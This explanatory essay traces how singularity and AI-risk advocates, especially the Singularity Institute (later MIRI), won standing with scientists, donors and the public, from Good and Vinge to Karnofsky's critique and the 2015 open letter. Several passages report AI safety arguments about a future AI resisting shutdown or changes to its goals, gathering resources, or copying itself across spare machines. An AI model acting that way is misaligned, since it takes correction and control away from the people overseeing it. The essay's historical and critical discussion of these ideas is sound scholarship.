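# How advocates of singularity and superintelligence research seek credibility with scientists, investors and the public

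## What are the singularity research communities, and whom do they need to convince?

The singularity research communities are a loose set of institutes, conferences, campaign groups and donors that took shape from about 2000. Their members think machines may come to exceed human intelligence and want society to prepare before that happens. Some look forward mainly to the benefits, but many of the best known fear an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their worry did much to start AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. In their early years these groups were small and held no official position, so they had to persuade others to do most of what they wanted done.

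"Superintelligence" means an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. "The Singularity" is a predicted point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, but people have used the term in at least three easily confused senses.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the futurists' term to this use. By the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann had applied the term to history in a conversation about accelerating technology, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased. Three writers then gave the idea its main forms.

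The British statistician I. J. Good made the most compact argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine by the end of the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

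Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted attention from the mechanism to what people can know in advance. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge thought writers of technically careful science fiction had met this difficulty first, because the further they extrapolated, the sooner they ran into a future they could not describe. He thought AI might bring about the change, but so might computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biological enhancement. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

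The inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the version of the Singularity that most newspaper readers know. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of technology provides the tools for the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. He estimated that this rate doubles about every ten years and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts his later predictions that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will merge with their machines, multiplying intelligence a billionfold. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as the period when the curve of progress looks vertical to an unenhanced human. He conceded that the growth rate stays finite throughout, and he rejected the idea that nobody can say anything useful about life afterward.

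Yudkowsky (2007) set these side by side as three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and an advocate of the intelligence explosion, observed that the modest forms of the three claims support one another while the strong forms collide. Anyone who extends a smooth curve of computing power to 2099 is making predictions about a period that, on the strong form of Vinge's thesis, nobody can predict. The same smooth curve also conflicts with a strong intelligence explosion, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then leave the old trend behind. (If the average fell below one, the process would peter out.)

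Yudkowsky complained about people who mix the schools together. He complained more bitterly about a fourth meaning, which readers pick up from a blog post about a newspaper article, in which the singularity is a religion of nerds who believe that some enormous nerdy thing is about to happen. A scientist who confuses the schools can easily assume that rejecting Kurzweil's curves and the dates he draws from them also refutes Good's argument, which doesn't depend on any curve. People can also make the opposite mistake of treating faster chips as proof that a machine could redesign itself, though faster chips do little by themselves to show this.

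Researchers who still use the term "intelligence explosion" have since divided it into types. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research institute Forethought, describes one that AI-written software could sustain alone, another that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" version that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. The software explosion would probably come first, because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory. These distinctions give outside experts specific claims to dispute.

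### The organisations and the circles around them

The oldest of the research institutes is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its stated mission, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Nova, in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quoted the institute's 2004 description of itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". After years of dismissal, it is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and works to prevent a catastrophe from the kind of machine it once hoped to build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at the University of Cambridge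 in 2012, and received much press coverage before it had any funding.

Conferences and teaching bodies reached more people with a less specific message. The Singularity Summit ran every year from 2006 to 2012. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found in 2008, teaches people about technologies close to market. *The Singularity Wars*, an insider's account from about 2013, describes the Summit as the Singularity Institute's main publicity device. Well-known speakers talked about whatever interested them, and by agreeing to appear they tacitly supported the institute's seriousness, though not its views. The institute eventually sold the Summit and the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, although the two organizations had little in common besides the word.

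Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful systems, were the last to form. MIRI has moved in the same direction. Yudkowsky argued publicly for a halt in 2023, and the institute set up a technical governance team the next year.

A few funders support all of these groups. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. Funders had become willing to give far more to an organisation that began on mailing lists.

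Those mailing lists belonged to transhumanists, who favour using technology to exceed human biological limits. Yudkowsky posted his "Plan to Singularity" to several of them on 1 January 2000, and his institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. The transhumanist and AI safety communities have always overlapped only partly. A transhumanist may care mostly about living longer and not particularly fear AI, and many people in AI safety don't want to be enhanced.

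The rationalist community formed between 2006 and 2009 around two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where Yudkowsky published long series of essays on reasoning well. It was also meant to recruit people, though it is ostensibly about thinking. A commenter under *The Singularity Wars* explained that writing about high technology had not attracted enough people able to think about the future "in non-crazy ways", so Yudkowsky tried to build a readership that could, and the institute then returned to AI.

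Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or effort. They weigh AI against poverty, disease and the treatment of farm animals, and an effective altruist may well conclude that money is better spent on malaria nets. Another commenter on the same page named charities of this kind, including the charity evaluator GiveWell, as the organizations most similar to MIRI outside the study of existential risk. Some people belong to all three circles, which helps explain why outsiders treat them as one.

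### Three audiences

The communities need scientists for technical knowledge of how AI systems work and for endorsements that other people take seriously. Scientists accept peer-reviewed work and results that others can check as proof. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, described a career of such results in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published with a transcript. One DeepMind system learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, another beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, where fifty years of laboratory work had yielded about 150,000. Arguments about a machine that nobody has built cannot be backed by comparable results. Standards of proof also differ between fields. Hassabis said he is regularly astounded when economists respond to his forecasts by asking where AI appears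 in GDP.

Investors and donors can give money. Commercial investors want a return, and Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's plan in 2010, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, left venture capitalists "quite confused". The company had a couple of million dollars, and for months its AI could not win a single point at Pong. Philanthropists expect no profit, so they have to judge an organization by its competence and focus. After the Summit was sold, a past donor to the Singularity Institute wrote in a comment on *The Singularity Wars* that they were now likely to give more, because it had been odd to give stage time to people who disagreed with the institute. One comment proves little about donors in general, but it suggests that an event that impressed a wide audience seemed like a distraction to someone funding it.

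The public can give political consent. Most people cannot check claims about self-improving machines, so they have to judge the person making them, and they ask what the subject has to do with their own lives. Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, told Hassabis that American opinion of AI is very negative. Hassabis, who runs an AI company, thought the public was right to be concerned. His explanation, which was an impression rather than a measurement, was that some of the negative opinion comes from executives who sound too certain and whom listeners may suspect of trying to raise money. He wanted the industry to cure diseases before talking any more about curing them.

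Some critics doubt that the communities sought public consent at all. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) objected in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that writers on superintelligence treat it as a technical problem of giving a machine the right goals, and leave out the economic system that will produce the machine. He calls this technocracy, especially the Singularity Institute's original plan, in which a few people would build a device that he took to be a replacement for human government. He proposes an economy that gives up on growth, but readers can accept his criticism without accepting that proposal.

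### Boundary-work

Scientists also decide who counts as a scientist. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this activity "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). In boundary-work, scientists attribute selected characteristics to science, such as its methods or values, to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity as "non-science". Gieryn studied what scientists gain by drawing this boundary, rather than proposing a test of what science is. He found that they gain authority and careers, keep both from people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference.

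Scientists draw the line between science and other fields differently depending on their rival. Gieryn's main case is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and lecturer who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he argued against engineers, whose inventions many Britons believed owed nothing to scientific research. Gieryn did not think him dishonest, since science has all of these features and Tyndall picked the ones he needed in each dispute.

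Another of Gieryn's cases shows how an appeal that wins one audience can lose another. Phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. In 1818 their champion, George Combe, told public audiences to observe nature for themselves and not defer to experts. He gained a popular reputation as a scientist and successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programmes in prisons, but anatomists saw his popular appeal as evidence against him. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology, and Combe answered that the experts had already made up their minds. He lost the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section. Phrenology was wrong, and Hamilton had experiments to set against it, but a correct theory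 that went to the public first could have met the same objection.

The singularity communities have had such boundaries drawn against them and have also drawn their own. *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, published on Scientific American's former blog network, introduced Yudkowsky as a smart person with preposterous beliefs, alongside a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. This comparison repeats Tyndall's contrast with religion. Yudkowsky, in turn, has separated his school from Kurzweil's and called what Singularity University does "technoyay".

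### The vocabulary in 2026

These terms are now used well beyond the mailing lists. Hassabis, now chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed a Google event in 2026 by saying that people would one day look back and see that they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". At Stanford that same week, he said he meant the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which he expects in about 2030. His usage is looser than any of the three older senses, though closest to Vinge's idea of a new era. He said he chose the word because society does not have long to prepare. Levin remarked that Google's press team might not have been so thrilled, which suggests that the term is still somewhat embarrassing even when a Nobel laureate uses it.

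On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord is voluntary, and Microsoft's chief executive was among those who attended without signing, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. Most of these measures would apply to systems already on sale, whether or not an intelligence explosion ever occurs.

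On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". IANS, in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, quoted his reason: "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest". In official American usage, the term may therefore cover any AI system, including many that are far less capable than the best humans. Its legal definition is not settled. Business Standard, in *US AI accord*, reported that the order calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, which puts the deadline in late November 2026.

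## Why was the Singularity Institute dismissed, and what did it change?

At least one AI researcher dismissed the Singularity Institute after confusing Good's idea of the Singularity with Kurzweil's. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in late 2011, described the incident in *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”* (2012), a post on LessWrong. A potential supporter found the institute's old website and sent its short summary to the researcher to find out whether to take the institute seriously. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading on, replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and the institute's researchers mostly took no position on how fast computing power would grow.

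Muehlhauser also described a friend in Britain who avoided the word "singularity" when he talked about AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental". One commenter under the post knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another thought that explaining the word's different meanings made matters worse, because a listener who already dislikes the curves hears a doctrinal squabble among people obsessed with them.

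These anecdotes cover only people whom the name put off, but it also attracted some. One commenter pointed out that people looking for Kurzweil's singularity would find the institute, and that some of them were clever and comfortable with strange ideas. The word also didn't keep the subject out of academic philosophy. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers replied to 26 contributions to a symposium on his article about the subject, and he used the word in the institute's sense, to mean an intelligence explosion. Another commenter doubted that the prestigious academic would have stayed for long under any name, since many of the institute's premises "seem more far fetched than singularity".

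### Papers, jargon and management

Readers who got past the institute's name found little published research, which is how academics judge one another. In March 2011, before he became an intern there, Muehlhauser pointed out that the institute was ten years old and had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. A LessWrong reader later asked how he would address the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were waiting for someone to write them up. Readers were not satisfied, and one asked where the progress was if the institute was solving the most important problems in mathematics and computer science. Muehlhauser agreed that the shortage of published research was probably many people's real reason for rejecting the institute.

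Secrecy made this harder to fix. Some readers suspected that the institute would hold back its best work for fear of helping someone build a dangerous machine. One observed that such an organisation needs people to take it seriously but cannot show them its evidence, so outsiders will reasonably suspect that it has none. Muehlhauser replied that the institute could do much of its research in the open, and that he was writing a list of open problems for the public.

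The institute's publications often used its own terminology. In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He cited none of the large philosophical literature on what a fully informed agent would want, and he coined his own terms, such as "spread" for "uncertainty" and "muddle" for "inconsistency". As a result, a specialist could not easily tell which parts of the paper were new. Muehlhauser used it to show what a journal would have wanted changed.

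"Friendly AI", the institute's term for an AI whose goals fit human values, caused a different misunderstanding, because outsiders thought they already knew what "friendly" meant. When people on LessWrong discussed new names for the institute, several wanted to avoid the word, and one warned that a stranger might imagine a project for "making androids to be friends with people". Staff had also started writing "at Singularity Institute" without "the", and one reader told Muehlhauser that this made them sound like a fly-by-night company whose employees didn't quite speak English.

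The institute also had ordinary management problems. In 2009 two employees stole $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. When Muehlhauser took over and telephoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. His appointment looked odd from outside, since he had gone from first contact to executive director in nine months. The staff also spread their effort widely. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed them about everything they were doing, one item was a plan for a panel of recognised experts to make sense of the scientific literature on subjects such as nutrition, which might be useful but has little to do with intelligent machines.

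### Karnofsky's critique

The interviewer was Holden Karnofsky, who founded the charity evaluator GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. Donors kept asking him about the institute. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity to do good, but that he was open to changing his mind and would attend that year's Singularity Summit. He gave his full reasons in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which raised three objections to the institute's ideas and then a longer series of complaints about the institute itself.

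Karnofsky began with the institute's plan. Its researchers expected a superintelligent AI to have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and to reshape the world to get the highest score. They therefore wanted to design a "Friendly" utility function before anyone built such a machine. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had succeeded, had a formal argument for the design's safety, and had had it checked by a hundred of the world's most able and experienced people. He still put the chance of catastrophe at more than 90% if someone switched the machine on. A LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, had compared the problem to cryptography, where experts with decades of practice still publish security proofs that are wrong or prove the wrong thing. By the institute's own account, a small mistake would be fatal, and nobody could run an experiment first.

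Karnofsky's second objection was that a powerful AI need not be an agent. He distinguished agents from tools. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, given the data they have, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the result and lets them decide. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but isn't designed to trick anybody into taking it. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software worked this way, so programmers could probably build a very capable AI and leave out the instruction to act. People could then use this tool to study how to make an agent safe. He thought the institute's papers assumed from the start that an AI would have goals of its own. If so, the institute was preparing for, and perhaps encouraging, the more dangerous design.

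He also thought the institute's work would matter only if the future took a very particular course. Specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that today's theory would be useless, like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Or "Friendliness" might turn out not to be a separate problem, because programmers already judge a program's intelligence largely by how helpful its answers are. He put the probability at more than 90% that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

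Karnofsky was a more sympathetic critic than these figures suggest. He considered reducing existential risk a promising cause for philanthropy. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if the only objections had been the usual doubts about whether advanced AI was close, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack anyone.

His first complaint about the organisation was that its arguments did not clearly answer his objections, though he had read a very large share of what it had published. He also thought that such momentous claims, if argued well, should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, but he found no statement on record from either man endorsing the institute's specific views. After watching them speak at the Summit, he suspected that they disagreed with it.

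The institute also set itself few tests that it could fail. Karnofsky calls such tests "feedback loops", in which someone tries something, sees how it goes and adjusts. A business gets them from its customers. The institute could have looked for them by developing a harmless, commercially useful invention, or by seeking the approval of people who did not already agree with it. He saw a group that believed itself unusually rational, without much evidence, and that tended to blame other people's irrationality when it failed to convince them. Its core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on AI. He also objected to a theft from the institute, and almost as much to the lack of a satisfactory public explanation of it.

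Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute's cause was so important that it deserved money even if it had only a tiny chance of success. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky did too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund earmarked for the cause and wait for a better organisation. He thought withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it.

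### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser read a draft before publication, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour.

Muehlhauser (2012) gave the full answer in July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, and conceded more than charities usually do. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and quoted a writer who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of a debate, filled the gaps with his best guesses and still ended up with very little. He thought he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the institute's leaders had many times been irrational about how to run an organisation. He also reported that the institute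 had won judgments against both former employees over the theft and recovered several thousand dollars, and that at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked the accounts.

He also accepted the complaint about endorsements. He said that, as far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get any, an explanation Karnofsky had not considered. He added that the leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI, and discussed the work of researchers associated with the institute.

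Muehlhauser mostly relied on Yudkowsky's separate answer on tool AI. Yudkowsky argued that tools and agents both require people who can read the mathematics of a program and see what it would do in the real world, and that the institute existed to find and employ such people. He also argued that a program that only gives advice would have many of the same hidden dangers as one that acts. Muehlhauser added that if six careful teams build tools, a seventh can still build an agent. Karnofsky had already considered this kind of race between teams. He doubted that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would apply a theory of Friendliness, and thought society would need security measures against such people instead. The two sides did not settle this disagreement in 2012.

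Muehlhauser was more convincing on the charge that the institute had bet on one narrow scenario. He argued that the case for concern did not require an intelligence explosion. If computing hardware becomes plentiful before anyone works out the software for general intelligence, the software's owners could then copy it onto all the spare machines, and one such AI could soon become billions without any of them redesigning itself. He admitted that the name "Singularity Institute" gave people good reason to think otherwise. The name could therefore mislead even a reader who knew the right definition.

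He said the staff focused on essays and training first because the institute had to build a community before it could get the few million dollars a year and the gifted mathematicians it needed to form a research team. He also pointed out that nobody could have foreseen every objection. Kurzweil thought the obvious way to make AI safe was to merge people with it, while the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought it was to build AIs that value a certain kind of complexity. The leading textbook did not mention tools as an obvious solution either. This excuses the institute for having no ready answer about tools, but it does not explain why so much of its other writing was unclear.

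### What the missing endorsements meant

Karnofsky reasoned, as many busy people would, that any important subject has a community of experts who know about it. If those experts did not support a group that claimed to have found a great danger, he thought, they probably had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to write them down. In 2012 his best guess was that computer scientists had in mind something like the distinction between tools and agents.

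Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk, and he gave a longer account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. By then he was making grants at Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of a GiveWell project. He had moved to San Francisco in 2013 and begun to meet more people who worked in machine learning. From them he learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious. He had taken their silence for a considered judgment, but they did not necessarily have any concrete reason for dismissing the risk.

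The reception of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* surprised him most. He had skimmed it in advance, found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it won a good deal of favourable attention, as scientific opinion was starting to shift more generally. The criticisms he saw did not persuade him, and none of the AI researchers among the critics used his argument about tools. A conference the following year strengthened his impression that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He did not treat the open letter that followed the conference as an endorsement of the book, because the letter was broadly worded.

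As he learned more about machine learning, he also lost some confidence in the argument. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had imagined a tool that would display its reasoning, but the new systems were much harder to inspect than he had assumed.

Karnofsky's new explanation for the missing endorsements was that no established field had the relevant expertise. The risks raised both technical and social questions, did not bear on any recognisable near-term problem and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. He called this a major update. It undermines his 2012 inference, which depended on a body of experts having looked at the question. It also limits what later endorsements can prove. If nobody in computer science was an expert on these risks in 2012, a famous computer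 scientist who began to worry in 2014 was not one either, though he could still judge the technical parts of the argument.

Karnofsky was impressed that Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed about the problem. Russell had co-written the textbook that Muehlhauser cited in 2012. A textbook discussion is weaker than an endorsement, but it suggests that at least one leading researcher already thought the subject worth a few pages. Karnofsky or the institute could have asked Russell for his view.

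The lack of endorsements did show that the institute had not looked for them, as Muehlhauser admitted. The success of a clearer book with a similar message also suggests that bad writing had lost the institute support. These defects matter to a donor choosing between organisations, but Karnofsky was wrong to treat them as evidence about the idea as well.

His own testimony also has limits. He relied heavily on conversations with friends and reports from a conference, and by then he was much closer to the effective altruists who had first told him about AI risk. He conceded in the Open Philanthropy document that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones, and that a reader who still held the old ones would not necessarily be unreasonable.

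### Journals, a plan and a narrower job

Muehlhauser had proposed the most obvious remedy, academic publication, before he had any authority to carry it out. In March 2011 he argued that publishing would persuade some donors to take the institute more seriously, make it look more credible in general, save its staff from answering the same questions repeatedly, and let other clever researchers understand the problems and perhaps help solve them.

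A month later he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, got to know the institute better and changed his mind. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, Muehlhauser (2011) observed that online articles seemed to have received more attention than comparable journal articles, which also took a lot of time, money and skill to produce. He also argued that editors disliked novelty and that it would be easier to work with established academics and influence them. In the video at the end of the year, he added that a journal could delay a paper by four months to two years, and that people trying to solve hard problems quickly should not spend dozens of hours adjusting sentences.

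Muehlhauser said that the institute had worked on decision theory in much the same way as the Polymath Project. In 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. In 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments and, in Gowers's view, solved it. But Gowers already had a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and his readers could check the proof. The institute had neither advantage, and its critics had not complained that it worked too slowly.

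Muehlhauser came to disagree with both posts. By 2012 he was writing papers again, partly because busy academics use peer review to decide what to read, and partly because writing them forced him to be clear and to cite related work. The institute still did most of its thinking in conversations and on mailing lists, but it now wrote up more of the results for outsiders.

As an intern, he had also spent more than a hundred hours on the institute's first strategic plan, which involved everyone in the organisation and which the board ratified. Karnofsky considered the plan and the monthly progress reports a modest improvement. Some goals were basic, such as a new website, and others were vague, such as "publish more papers". Karnofsky could not find any goal that the institute had clearly agreed to be measured by.

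The plan did narrow the institute's work. Yudkowsky's essays on rationality had brought people in, as he had hoped, and so had *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry Potter. According to Muehlhauser, the story accounted for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the institute's summer 2011 matching campaign. But many people saw no connection between rationality training and AI. The institute moved most of its rationality work to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, so that people could support either one without the other.

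The institute gave up the Summit next. This was harder because the Summit brought in a lot of its revenue, according to one commenter in the naming discussion. Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012, and after that the institute did only research.

### The new name

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI said in its announcement that it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale of the Summit, so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University.

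This was true, but Muehlhauser had been asking for new names months before the sale because he worried that the word "singularity" was driving away the people the institute most needed to reach. He wrote that the idea of a new name was not originally his and that the institute almost certainly wouldn't act on it within the next year. The sale seems to have forced the institute to do what it had only vaguely intended. It also let the institute explain the change without telling loyal supporters that the old name was an embarrassment.

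In the announcement, MIRI made a milder version of the reputational argument. It reported from its market research that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They had also warned that an institute's work can change, and recommended a general name like those universities use. A commenter in the earlier discussion had similarly advised sounding like a prestigious place that does technical research, perhaps with a university attached. Many other suggestions were more descriptive, such as the Center for AI Safety, and some were jokes, such as the Center for Slightly Less Probable Extinction. One person had objected that "machine" made people think of robots.

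Other critics thought the institute's isolation mattered more than its name. One complained on LessWrong that it had no public affiliation with mainstream institutions that had relevant expertise. Another reader replied that LessWrong was a joint project with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and that the Summit's partners included Google and Scientific American. These connections were real, but conference partners do not check anyone's research. Karnofsky had similarly criticized the institute for making little effort to engage people who disagreed with it and for choosing too many of its staff and advisers from among those who already shared its assumptions. A new name could not fix these problems. Muehlhauser thought the institute gained something from independence, since it could pursue stranger ideas and hire people with unusual backgrounds while its colleagues at Oxford supplied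 the academic credibility.

Other organisations in the same circles have changed their names for different purposes. The World Transhumanist Association adopted the name Humanity+ in 2008 as part of an effort to seem more humane. The new name dropped an unfamiliar word, but the association still promoted transhumanism openly on its website. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when it wanted to work with many donors beyond the couple who had supplied most of its money. It was already a large and well-known funder, so it had much less need than the Singularity Institute to escape a bad first impression.

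The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the new name reflected a change of emphasis. Ministers wanted the institute to concentrate on crime and national security, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technical staff could continue much of their earlier work. The new name was a loss for people who had hoped "safety" would cover discrimination, though it may have appealed to those who thought "safety" too broad or too timid.

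None of these changes had a comparison group, and all of them happened alongside other changes. Within about two years of getting a new director, MIRI sold its conference, handed over its rationality training, tightened its finances and put more effort into technical research. Then Bostrom's book appeared, and machine learning improved rapidly. The market research asked people for their reactions to a name, so it cannot show how much of the improvement in MIRI's reputation came from the name rather than from these other changes.

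A name change more plausibly helps in small ways early on. An AI researcher who received MIRI's summary in 2013 had no reason to answer with a critique of Kurzweil, and a mathematician could put the institute on a CV without having to explain the Singularity. These advantages get an organisation's work read, but whether readers are persuaded then depends on its arguments and conduct. When Karnofsky explained why he had changed his mind about AI risk, he mentioned that MIRI had improved its operations and become more focused. He listed this after the reception of *Superintelligence* and what he had learned about machine learning, and he did not list the new name.

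## How did concern about superintelligence gain standing among scientists?

The first group of leading AI researchers to officially examine concern about superintelligence was mostly unimpressed. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. None of them worked for the Singularity Institute. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described them as thoughtful computer scientists reflecting on how machine intelligence would affect society. Their brief from AAAI included the prospect that machines would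 surpass human intelligence and "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Its organisers modelled it on a 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, where biologists agreed on precautions for moving genes between species. The AI researchers saw no need for anything similar. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling that the field's progress deserved careful study but no urgent action. Warnings of danger had come from outside AI, and the panel found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This is boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described, since it concerns the source of the warnings as much as their content. Even so, the panel probably made the subject easier to raise, because a computer scientist could now cite a study by the field's own society.

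Five years later, according to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally started to work. This is one scientist's impression on a slide, but he had co-chaired the sceptical panel. If he is right, researchers became more worried mainly because of results in their own laboratories, and advocates deserve only part of the credit for what followed.

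### Institutes, a book and a letter

While most computer scientists ignored superintelligence, a few philosophers worked on it in universities. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom popularised the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* names him and Stuart Russell among the established academics who brought such questions to mainstream researchers. Bostrom's institute at Oxford had given philosophers a place to work on the subject, and in 2016 Russell founded one for computer scientists, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024, after the faculty it belonged to had stopped it from hiring and raising money for several years.

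Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument in steps that a scientist could dispute one at a time. Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable system might pursue something trivial. He also argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and prevent people from changing the goal, which researchers call "instrumental convergence". The book's reception helped change Karnofsky's mind about what scientists thought. However, its effect is hard to separate from that of the technology, because the book came out just as Selman's colleagues were seeing computers recognise objects in photographs.

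In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark had helped to found the year before, invited AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about superintelligence. Thousands of people signed the open letter that followed, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The attached list of topics ran from legal liability for self-driving cars to the control of machines smarter than people. Researchers could sign because they cared about any one of these topics, so the letter was easy to support, but the signatures were weak evidence of what anyone thought about superintelligence. Elon Musk promised $10 million for research grants, which meant that scientists could now get funding to work on such concerns.

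### Ordinary machine-learning problems

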